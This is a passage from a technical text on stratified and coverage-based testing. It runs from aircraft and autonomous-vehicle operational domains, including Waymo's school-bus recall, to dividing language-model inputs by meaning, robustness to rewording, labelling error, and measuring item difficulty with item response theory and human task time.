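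Errors in estimating how often each condition occurs can matter as much as test results. Suppose a train's detector fails 5% of the time in fog and 0.1% of the time otherwise. If fog is estimated to occur 1% of the time, the calculated overall failure rate is 0.15%. If fog occurs 4% of the time on this line, the true rate is 0.30%. A national average for fog could easily be that far off for a line along a river.

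Dependencies between parameters are harder to check than the marginal distribution of each one. If fog occurs 4% of the time and darkness 25%, the two could coincide anywhere from never to 4% of the time. A model that assumes independence predicts 1%, so a detector that fails only in dark fog could fail four times as often as predicted. The representativeness check by Stefani and colleagues also misses dependencies, because it compares each parameter with its target separately.

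Wiesbrock replies that any approximation is better than none, and reports experiments in which even rough probability models did significantly better than combinatorial test selection. An explicit model also lets a customer or auditor dispute a particular number. A tester who reports an average pass rate without choosing probabilities still assigns them implicitly through the mix of tests.

### Complete coverage in aviation

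In its guidance for aircraft systems with machine-learned components, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the test data to cover a component's whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but doesn't specify how to measure that level. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces*, Stefani and colleagues interpret this strictly, dividing the ODD into boxes and requiring at least one test in every box that matters.

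The paper's example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. Dividing these inputs into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins respectively gives 55,296,000 boxes.

The team first stops dividing two of the inputs, the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice, which leaves 192,000 boxes. They then remove situations they judge can't become dangerous. With six seconds left, for example, an aircraft climbing at the maximum of 3,200 feet per minute gains 320 feet. A near collision means passing within 100 feet, so they remove altitude differences above 420 feet. They also remove cases in which the aircraft are already moving apart. These removals leave 76,416 boxes.

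The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations fell into only 2,001 of the remaining boxes, or 2.6%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, and most of the data landed in the same places. The method also lists every empty box, so engineers can turn each one into a new test.

The physical limits are a good reason to remove boxes. The first reduction, by 99.7%, is more questionable. For the other aircraft's vertical speed, it is harmless only while that aircraft flies level, as it did in these simulations. If that aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at six seconds would be 740 feet instead of 420. The previous advice also affects what the system advises next, so the same box could pass after one piece of advice and fail after another.

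Stefani and colleagues describe full coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. A single test fills a box, even if the system gives the wrong advice. They add that two inputs in the same box may look very different to the network. Giving every box equal weight can also direct testing effort to situations that rarely arise, though Stefani and colleagues would let developers drop very improbable combinations if the authority agrees.

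Some of the same researchers have tried to derive the domain from data instead of asking experts to write it. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a smooth bump around each recorded condition. The height $\alpha_i(x)$ of bump $i$ at a new condition $x$ is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the bumps as

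$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_i \bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

and count $x$ as inside the domain if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. Two bumps with a height of 0.5 at $x$ therefore give 0.75. The team sets the threshold with recordings they held back, so that it wrongly excludes only a small share of them. If a condition known to be outside the domain scores too high, they shrink the nearby bumps.

This captures links between conditions that experts might miss, such as landing speeds that depend on the weather. It doesn't produce an operational profile, because recording the same condition again doesn't change the shape of the domain. It can also make coverage claims misleading, because a domain drawn around a set of recordings will look well covered by those same recordings. A condition that no one has recorded ends up outside the domain, even if the aircraft will meet it.

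### Whether coverage predicts safe driving

No study seems to compare vehicles' coverage scores with their later crash rates, so the evidence is indirect. Coverage clearly helps to find faults, as when the simulated locomotive missed large cubes that a less systematic test would have left out. Waymo's record also shows that an automated fleet can be much safer than human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. But a comparison with human drivers can't separate the effect of test coverage from the effects of better sensors and never being drunk.

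The same company's cars have also failed inside a familiar class. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and Waymo had programmed its cars to do so. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes cars that stopped or slowed down, then sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing. The cars also had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as blocking the bus and needing to move.

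The first known case happened on 22 September, but Waymo's engineers identified the problem only in October. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

None of the coverage measures would necessarily have revealed the problem. "Stopped school bus" was already on the list, so it added nothing to the estimated probability of unseen types. A table of road, weather and traffic combinations wouldn't have an entry for whether the software had classified the car as being in the way. Miles driven with earlier releases provided little evidence, because the two features had coexisted without this problem until the prediction method changed.

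The problem continued after that fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly in Austin on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The input was again a stopped school bus, but this time a person outside the vehicle made the error.

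In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The article mentions 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. An email from the regulator, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), shows that the Austin school district had already counted 19 by 24 November 2025, so the later incidents there must be additional. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

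These counts don't give a failure rate, because they leave out the stopped buses that the cars waited for or passed correctly. They also don't show that the cars are worse than human drivers. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning. However, the counts show that an overall safety record reveals little about a small stratum. Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where its cars were also passing school buses illegally.

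If a Waymo car waited correctly at 299 independently chosen school buses, that would bound its failure rate at such stops below 1%, but only for the software release it was running. After an update, Waymo would have to repeat the tests or show that the change can't affect what the car does at a school bus. Showing that is hard when the update changes how the car predicts what others on the road will do, because those predictions matter in almost every scenario.

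## Dividing language-model inputs by meaning

Testers usually sort requests to a language model by what they mean or ask for, and each resulting stratum is a *semantic regime*. Requests have no scales like the speed and gap that let a tester place a cut-in on a grid, and their easily measured properties, such as the number of words, reveal little about what a good answer would be.

### One prompt in seven schemes

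A parent might type "My daughter weighs 16 kilos. ¿Cuántos ml de ibuprofeno le doy?", asking in Spanish how many millilitres of ibuprofen to give her. A test designer could assign this prompt to a regime by any of at least seven attributes.

| Attribute | Possible regime | Why a tester might choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Calculation | It is also a request for advice |
| Subject | Medicine | It could count as childcare |
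| Language | Spanish | The first sentence is in English |
| User intent | Treating a sick child | The text doesn't show who is asking or why |
| Format | Short free text | The answer needs a number and a unit |
| Length of interaction | One message | The model may have to ask something back |
| Tools available | None | With web search, the model could check a leaflet |

The first four attributes concern meaning. The last three describe the circumstances, but they can change which response is right. Ibuprofen syrup comes in several strengths, so a careful reply to this message would ask which one the parent has. If the parent had mentioned the strength two messages earlier, the right reply to the same message would be a specific dose.

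Each scheme can hide gaps in a test suite that another would reveal. A suite might contain 500 medical questions, all in English, and 500 questions in Spanish, none of them medical. It would have plenty of tests in both the medical and Spanish regimes, but none resembling a medical question in Spanish.

### Taxonomies written in advance

The most direct method is to list the regimes first and then find tests for each. HELM, which Liang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, did this for general-purpose language models. The team laid out combinations of task, domain and language, chose 16 as the core set, and ran the same models on them. Before that, developers had tested the average model on 17.9% of that set, and the team raised this to 96%. Because the team made the list first, readers could see what the tests left out, including most languages other than English.

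CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) sorts tests by capability, such as handling negation, and by three types of test. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) names these types as minimum functionality, invariance and directional expectation. For the dosage prompt, a minimum functionality test would be a simple question with a known answer. An invariance test would replace "daughter" with "son" and require the same dose. A directional test would raise the child's weight and require that the dose not fall. The last two don't need an answer key because they compare two outputs. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

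Safety testers classify inputs by hazard instead of capability. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, suicide and self-harm, and specialized advice. The dosage question would come under specialized advice. A question about how much ibuprofen is lethal would use nearly the same words but belong under suicide and self-harm. An algebra question would fit none of the categories, because they cover only inputs where testers expect harm.

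Srinivasan and Abdel build classes from eight attributes of a person, such as religion, occupation and income. They write a request about someone, change one or more attributes, and compare the tone of the model's two replies. In one pair, the model assesses a loan application from a man and then from a woman. Their test checks whether the model treats the classes equally, rather than assuming that it does.

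On GPT-4, the method had a fault detection rate of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for simple templates. The faults are changes in tone, and not all of them are unfair. For example, replacing every attribute can turn a low-income applicant into a high-income one, whose finances may warrant a different tone.

### Classes from an agent's tools

Language models increasingly work as *agents*, which act by calling software functions. These functions have formal parameters, so testers can define classes almost as precisely as for the ticket machine. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps.

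1. For each parameter, a language model divides what users might say into valid, invalid and underspecified requests. If the parameter is a month, 1 to 12 are valid, 13 is invalid, and "last month" depends on the context.
2. The language model divides each of these groups further, for instance by date format.
3. It writes one ordinary request for each resulting class. The tool then rewords the request without changing the user's intent and tries the versions that seem most likely to cause a mistake.

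The agent should carry out valid requests, reject invalid ones or warn the user, and ask for the missing information when a request is underspecified. An agent controlling a smart lock failed at all three. When asked to let Tom in for an hour the next morning, it entered 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist. It granted permanent access when asked for weekly access, which the lock doesn't support. It also opened the door for the whole day when asked to let someone in "tomorrow", without asking about times.

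Feng and colleagues also checked how well two existing agent benchmarks cover these classes. Their percentages work out to the following counts for four functions.

| Function | Benchmark | Test cases | Classes | Classes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Agent-SafetyBench | 60 | 35 | 4 |
| Type a search | Agent-SafetyBench | 100 | 7 | 1 |
| Grant guest access | ToolEmu | 4 | 19 | 5 |
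| Pay a bill | ToolEmu | 1 | 25 | 5 |

A hundred search tests all fall into one class, while a single bill payment test covers five, one for each parameter. None of the ToolEmu tests for the examined functions contains an invalid value. Agent-SafetyBench includes invalid values for three of its six functions and underspecified requests for only one. The benchmarks were designed for other purposes, and a language model defined the classes, so a different division would give different percentages. But any sensible division would show the absence of invalid requests.

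Within five tries per class, the testing tool found an error by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in 61% of the valid classes for financial tools and 73% of the invalid ones. The testing tool picks the wordings most likely to fail and counts a class if any of them does, so these percentages aren't failure rates.

Much newer models still handle invalid inputs poorly. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on engineering problems about beams, including 20 with a flaw that should have led it to reject them. It rejected none. When the researchers stated the rule about supports explicitly and added that all the data were exact, it rejected 5 of the 20. It never rejected a sound problem. The improvement could be chance (P = 0.0625), but the model still missed 15 of the 20 flawed problems in the clearer version, which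 is worse performance than sound problems alone would suggest.

Tool parameters provide no classes for requests that don't involve a tool. Each class also covers only one parameter, so tests in every class can still miss a failure that occurs only when values of different parameters are combined, such as a second guest at midnight.

### Clusters of real use

Testers can start with what users actually ask instead of guessing. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin et al., 2024) groups conversations with the Claude models in four steps. A language model first summarizes each conversation. A second program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that summaries with similar meanings are close together. A standard clustering algorithm then groups nearby summaries. Finally, a language model names each cluster and arranges the clusters into a hierarchy.

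In a test on artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. In a million real conversations, developing web and mobile apps was the largest category, at over 10%. Clusters like these provide both strata and their approximate weights, whereas a written taxonomy provides only the strata. However, to protect privacy, Clio drops clusters with too few users, so the rarest types of input are missing from its results.

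*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a test suite's coverage with embedding clusters. A suite would cover a region of meaning if it contained a prompt from that region's cluster. The paper suggests a second measure that counts combinations of task type, style and complexity. It reports no experiments on either measure.

The model under test may treat two inputs differently even if their embeddings are close. "How many ml of ibuprofen for a 16 kg child?" and "How many ml of ibuprofen for a 61 kg child?" would probably fall in the same cluster, although the second either describes an unusual patient or contains a typing error.

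### Groups found from failures

Another approach is to run the tests first and look for groups of inputs on which the model does badly. *Slice discovery* methods automate this. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues (2022), embeds the inputs, groups those that are close in meaning and have similar errors, and then searches for a phrase that describes each group. The team tested it on 1,235 cases that each contained a known group with unusually many errors. It found the right group in only 36% of them, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

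EvalTree, by Zeng and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to benchmarks for language models. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, and EvalTree repeatedly clusters these descriptions into a tree, from broad skills down to narrow ones. It then calculates the tested model's accuracy at each branch and reports the branches where it is significantly low. Training data collected for these weaknesses improved models more than data chosen in other ways.

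When a tester singles out groups of inputs because the model failed on them often, their failure rates need to be measured again on new inputs before being reported. Suppose a model fails 10% of the time on every kind of input, and a tester divides 2,000 results into 100 groups of 20. About four groups will have at least five failures by chance, an apparent failure rate of 25% or more. If the tester reports only those groups, readers will mistake chance results for real weaknesses. On new inputs from the same groups, the model would fail about 10% of the time.

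### Covering requirements or activations

All these methods count which kinds of input the tests include. Two other measures of adequacy count something else.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a program's tests check every requirement in the prompt that a language model used to write the program. One prompt asks for a function that averages the whole numbers from $n$ to $m$, rounds the result, converts it to binary, and returns −1 if $n$ is greater than $m$. If the model leaves out the last rule, the tests can reach 100% code coverage without revealing the omission, just as tests that ran every line of the ticket machine's program could fail to reveal that the senior price was missing.

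Their method splits the prompt into requirements. For each test, it measures the probability a language model gives to the statement that the test follows from the prompt. It then strengthens the model's attention to one requirement and measures again. If the probability rises enough, the test counts as covering that requirement.

Tambon and colleagues had a small model write extra tests for faulty programs, guided by either the requirements or the code that existing tests had not covered. On one set of tasks, the requirement-guided tests detected 43 of 88 faults and the code-guided tests detected 16. On a harder set, they detected 39 and 16 of 68 faults, respectively. The code-guided tests still found nine faults that the requirement-guided tests missed.

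Part of the gap comes from the oracle, the outputs that the tests expect. On the first set, the tests written with code guidance made 54 of the 88 faulty programs behave differently from a correct one but mostly did not identify the fault, which suggests that many of these tests expected the wrong output. The model that wrote them was given the faulty program and may have copied its behavior. Prompt coverage also concerns the requirements of only one prompt at a time, so a perfect score for a booking system is no evidence about how the language model would handle a request for a payroll system.

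For agents, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes counting the tools, decision paths and states that tests reach. This is closer to conventional code coverage, because a tester can see which tools an agent never used.

*Neuron coverage* is the share of a network's units that a test suite activates. In the simplest version, which the tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, a test covers a unit if it raises the unit's output above a threshold.

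In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven such coverage measures on language models from BERT (2018) to an early LLaMA. They took 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly and altered each in two similar ways, one that caused a wrong answer and one that didn't. If coverage tracked errors, the copies that caused wrong answers should have raised it much more than the harmless copies did. Across 33 combinations of measure and model type, they raised it by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points more.

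With a low threshold, BERT had 100% coverage on the original inputs alone and no failures, although a small change to each input was enough to make the model fail. The measures reflected variety better, increasing with the spread of the inputs in 26 of the 33 combinations and with the balance between categories in 30.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported similar problems in image networks, where raising neuron coverage led to test suites that revealed fewer defects and contained pictures that looked less natural. The language models in the newer study are old and small by current standards, but there is no evidence that the link between activation and error is stronger in larger models.

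### Changing a question without changing its regime

With any of these methods, one test can represent a group only if the model performs similarly across that group. Researchers can check this by changing a question without moving it to another group and seeing whether the model still answers correctly.

The best-known check is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2025. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions, and the team concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

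Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. The change was significant for only 8 of the 20. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. For five of the eight, it also lost significance whenever they changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt.

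This weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the problems are interchangeable. Accuracy on the originals was measured from only 100 answers per model, so a drop of a few points could easily go undetected. If larger numbers make a model fail more often, "school mathematics problem" is too broad a class, just as "dog" was for a classifier that struggled with black dogs. A tester could split the class by the size of the numbers. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now outdated.

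Irrelevant additions have mixed effects on newer models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring lowered accuracy, and models that reason step by step by default lost about as much as models that can't. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most models stayed accurate when the researchers added 32 irrelevant rules to a four-step logic puzzle. Several still scored 100% with 128 added rules, though one fell to 65% with 64. An extra logical rule is probably easier to ignore than a passage written to look relevant.

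Rewording changes even less, since the content stays the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions from four benchmarks and gave them to 13 models. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording of the school mathematics problems and averaged 89.7% across wordings. For most models and benchmarks, the difference was about 5 points or less.

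Answers to individual questions were much less stable. GPT-3.5's score on the same problems rose by 1.5 points when the researchers used its most common answer across wordings instead of its answer to the original wording. The two answers differed on 12.7% of the questions, but gains on some questions offset losses on others.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed six multiple-choice benchmarks in several ways. For each kind of change, they recorded the largest drop in accuracy that any version caused on each benchmark, then averaged these drops.

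| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words | 6.5 points | 9.3 points |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added persona, emotion or explanation | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change would lower performance less. Newer models have replaced both models, and GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. Still, the table makes it hard to justify putting multiple-choice questions from careful and careless typists in one class.

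The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the type of paraphrase. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words lowered 23 models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging sentences lowered them by 1.6. Romanou and colleagues suggest one reason why paraphrasing can appear not to lower scores. A language model wrote their paraphrases, and it may have reworded the questions in a style that is easier for other models.

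### What remains when uniformity is only statistical

If rewording can flip an answer, then a single question is itself a small stratum. Its members are the ways of asking it, and it has its own failure rate. Romanou and colleagues separate this variation from the differences between questions. Let $Y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let $D$ be the question and let $P$ be the wording. Then

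$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]$$

The first term is large when some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large when the model answers the same question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

Two models can both have 80% accuracy but differ in how wording affects their answers. Model A gets four-fifths of the questions right in every wording and the rest wrong in every wording. Model B gets every question right in four-fifths of its wordings. Both have a total variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, which comes entirely from the questions for A and entirely from the wording for B. In the experiments, wording accounted for up to half of a model's variance. Each prompt ran only once, so some of this share may come from answers that would have changed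 on a second run with the same wording.

A regime can still have a well-defined failure rate in both cases. If a tester samples questions and wordings as users would send them, the failure rate is 20% for both models, and the weighted sum over regimes works as before. But with model B, unlike model A, a tester who sees one correct answer to a question can't conclude that the next user who asks it will also get a correct answer.

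The tests also have to include realistic wording. A benchmark usually includes each question only once, in clean prose. If users make typing errors, the benchmark measures only a small part of the range of inputs it is meant to cover, and adding more cleanly written questions won't correct the result.

Some researchers count a question as right only if the model answers every version correctly. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report in *The Wording Effect* that the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% on school mathematics problems in their original wording but only 38.2% by this stricter standard. The strict score depends heavily on the number of versions, which averaged about 20 across the benchmarks in the study. A model that failed each version independently 5% of the time would get all 20 right with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The strict score is useful to someone who needs the same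 answer every time, but it doesn't estimate how often users will see a wrong answer.

A tester can instead set a statistical requirement for each question. Ma and colleagues suggest describing a programming task in 100 equivalent ways and expecting working code for at least 95 of them. Bhardwaj similarly asks whether an agent passes with sufficient probability, and adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for when there are too few runs to decide.

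Averages are harder to interpret when regimes overlap. Suppose medical questions make up 5% of use, prompts in mixed languages make up 2%, and prompts that are both make up 0.1%. If the model always fails on the last group and never elsewhere, a report would show failure rates of 2% for medicine and 5% for mixed languages. Neither rate would show that the model fails on every medical question in mixed languages. Finding the problem requires a separate failure rate for prompts with both attributes, and a suite of 1,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use would contain about one such prompt.

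### When the labels are wrong

A written rule assigns an age to a ticket class without error, but a person or another model has to decide which prompts are medical. Testers usually use a model to classify the prompts in large suites and usage logs.

Even a fairly accurate labeller can distort a small regime. Suppose 2% of prompts are medical. The labeller recognizes 90% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the others as medical. Out of 10,000 prompts, it labels 180 medical prompts correctly and adds 98 that don't belong, so 35% of the supposed medical regime is something else. If the tested model fails on 20% of medical prompts and 2% of others, the measured failure rate in this regime is

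$$\frac{180 \times 20\% + 98 \times 2\%}{278} \approx 13.7\%$$

The tester would also put the regime's weight at 2.8% instead of 2%. This calculation assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the tested model's failures. That is doubtful when the labeller is also a language model, because a prompt in mixed languages may cause errors in both. The hardest medical prompts would then be the most likely to be missing from the medical regime.

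Rewording experiments have the same weakness, since someone has to decide whether two versions mean the same thing. Thakur and colleagues used one language model to write the versions, another to check that the answer hadn't changed, and a third to grade the replies. Using different models in these roles lowered the average share of answers that went from right to wrong from 45.9% to 34.0%. The ranking of the tested models barely changed, so it is more reliable than the measured size of the effect. The team didn't check the labels against human judgment.

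In one of their examples, the original problem gives the thickness of two books, describes two more in relation to them, and asks for the total thickness. One version rewrites this as a series of questions, and Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information to answer. The excerpt of this version that they print contains no measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4's reply was correct and the label was wrong.

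Other teams did use human checks. Faghih and colleagues had people judge about 1,250 pairs of questions, and these judgments matched the automatic labels in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. If the remaining pairs were paraphrases that had changed the question, they could explain much of a 4-point fall in accuracy. But a stricter check with several automatic judges did not change the study's conclusions. Romanou and colleagues found that 99.8% of the altered prompts they checked kept all the information needed to answer. Most of those checks were automatic, but three experts also labelled samples of the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words.

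The same kind of check works for regimes. If people review a random sample of the prompts labelled medical and another of the rest, the tester can estimate both kinds of labelling error and correct the weight and the failure rate. The second sample has to be large. In the example above, the 20 medical prompts that the labeller missed are among 9,722 others, so a person would have to read nearly 500 prompts to expect to find one.

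## How difficulty is defined and measured

Testers can also sort inputs by difficulty. A *difficulty tier* is a stratum of test items (single questions or tasks) with similar difficulty on a stated scale. A regime such as "medical questions in Spanish" can contain both trivial questions and ones that every model fails, so its measured failure rate depends heavily on which questions the tester collected. Tiers can reduce this mixing, but only if the scale reflects what makes the tested model fail.

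### Four notions of difficulty

One way to measure an item's difficulty is to ask an expert how hard it looks. Researchers can also measure how long people take to answer it, what share of people get it right, or how many of a large set of AI models fail it. Or they can rate what the item demands, such as knowledge or reasoning. The table gives invented but plausible figures for three tasks.

| Task | Expert's level (1–5) | Human time | Models that fail | Rated demands (0–5) |
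|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up 300 prices | 1 | 20 minutes | 10% | Attention 4, reasoning 1, knowledge 0 |
| Name the village a regional cheese comes from | 2 | 5 seconds | 85% | Attention 0, reasoning 0, knowledge 4 |
| Prove an inequality from a mathematics olympiad | 5 | 90 minutes | 40% | Attention 2, reasoning 5, knowledge 3 |

Sorting the tasks by the expert's difficulty rating, human time, model failures or attention required gives four different orders. The cheese question is the quickest for a person who knows the answer but the hardest for the models. The expert rates the sum as the easiest task, but it requires the most attention.

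Measuring difficulty by counting model failures is close to circular, like sorting a program's inputs by whether they fail, even though it seems the most direct way to predict failures. Tiers built from earlier models' failures avoid this problem only to the extent that a new model fails on the same items.

### Item response theory

Exam designers have long used *item response theory*, or IRT, to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. In the simplest version, each test taker has an ability $s$, each item has a difficulty $b$, and

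$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-b)}}$$

A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty would change none of these results. Analysts therefore have to fix the zero point, for instance at the average ability.

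This version assumes that success rises equally steeply with ability on every item. The two-parameter version adds a *discrimination* $a$ for each item, which multiplies the difference:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(s-b)}}$$

Suppose an item has difficulty 0. If its discrimination is 2, models with abilities of −1 and 1 answer it correctly 12% and 88% of the time, so it separates them well. If its discrimination is 0.2, they answer correctly 45% and 55% of the time, so their answers provide very little evidence about which model is better.

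In both versions, a weak enough model always fails. But on a multiple-choice question with four options, even a model that knows nothing is right about a quarter of the time. The three-parameter version adds a guessing floor $c$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c+\frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(s-b)}}$$

With $c = 0.25$ and $a = 1$, the model with ability 1 answers the item of difficulty 2 correctly 45% of the time instead of 27%. Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, uses this version.

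### Fitting the model to results

The data are a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 for each right answer or a 0 for each wrong one. Fitting means finding the abilities and item parameters that make the observed table most probable. It relies on *local independence*, the assumption that once the ability and item parameters are fixed, success on one item doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The probability of the table is then the product of its cells' probabilities.

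Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 2, and a model gets the first two right and the third wrong. If its ability were 0, the probability of this result would be $0.73 \times 0.50 \times 0.88$, or about 32%. For an ability of 3, it would be about 25%. The probability is highest, at about 48%, for an ability of 1.24, so that is the model's estimated ability.

The item parameters are unknown at first, so a program can hold them fixed while it improves its estimates of the models' abilities, then hold the abilities fixed while it improves the item parameters, and repeat. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to fit 2,211 models on up to 12,032 items. A widely used older program failed to converge on four of the paper's six large benchmarks.

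Estimation can fail when every entry in a row or column of the table of model results is the same. If no model solves an item, for example, raising the item's estimated difficulty always makes the observed results more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Analysts prevent this by adding prior assumptions about plausible values, but those assumptions then largely determine the estimate, because the results can show only that the item is very hard for these models, not how hard.

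In one-parameter item response theory, models tested on the same items rank in the same order as they do by accuracy. The two-parameter version can change the order because it weights each right answer by the item's discrimination.

### Choosing the next item

A tester with known item parameters can skip items that would reveal little. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, choose each item by its *Fisher information*, a measure of how much the answer would sharpen the ability estimate. In the two-parameter version it is

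$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where $P$ is the chance of a right answer at the current estimate. For a given discrimination, the information is greatest when $P$ is one half, so the best item is one whose difficulty matches the model's ability. The program gives the model that item, updates the estimate, and repeats until it has used its budget of items.

If a model has ability 1 and every item has discrimination 1, an item of difficulty 1 has information of 0.25 and one of difficulty 5 has only 0.018. The tester would need about 14 of the harder items to get as much information as one item matched to the model's ability provides.

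Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item parameters on results from 102 models, then tracked six other models during training. On the knowledge test MMLU, their method used one fiftieth as many items as random sampling, yet it predicted the models' ranks on a related benchmark better and its results fluctuated less. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same method to safety tests.

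Choosing items to match each model's ability saves effort when the aim is to measure that ability, but the raw results no longer estimate how often the model would fail in use. The items are matched, so a weak model and a strong one will both fail about half of those they are given. The method also tends to avoid items that every model fails. Those items don't help rank models, but a tester who wants to know where a system is unsafe may need them most.

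### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) defines an item's difficulty by the demands of the task, not by whether models fail it. It introduces 18 scoring rubrics, one for each kind of demand. GPT-4o reads each item and rates each demand from 0 to 5. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the rubrics, including those for logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, verbal comprehension and five kinds of knowledge.

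An item's difficulty can be described by a profile of its level on each of several demands, rather than by a single number. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes this profile as what a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly. Comparing profiles can reveal, for example, that a benchmark meant to test reasoning mostly requires knowledge. Researchers can also run a model on items with known profiles, find the level of each demand at which it starts to fail, and use these levels to predict its success on a new item.

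An item's demands stay the same as models improve, unlike the share of models that fail it. Testers can also rate the demands of live requests, because they don't need the answer or other models' results to do so. They can then estimate how much of the operational profile falls in each tier, which isn't possible when strata depend on the answer, as in the chemical-hazard study.

The ratings depend on a language model's judgment, although Zhou and colleagues had people check them. Even a correct high rating doesn't guarantee that the tested model will fail. A model that has memorized a chemistry textbook may do better on a chemistry question with a knowledge demand of 4 than on a question about local bus routes with a demand of 2. Only test results can show whether a demand predicts failure.

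### Difficulty in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time, the curve has the form

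$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

This is the two-parameter IRT curve, except that the logarithm of human time replaces the fitted difficulty and all tasks share one slope $m$. The *time horizon* $h$ is the task length, in human time, at which the agent's predicted success rate is 50%. It is not how long the agent can work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

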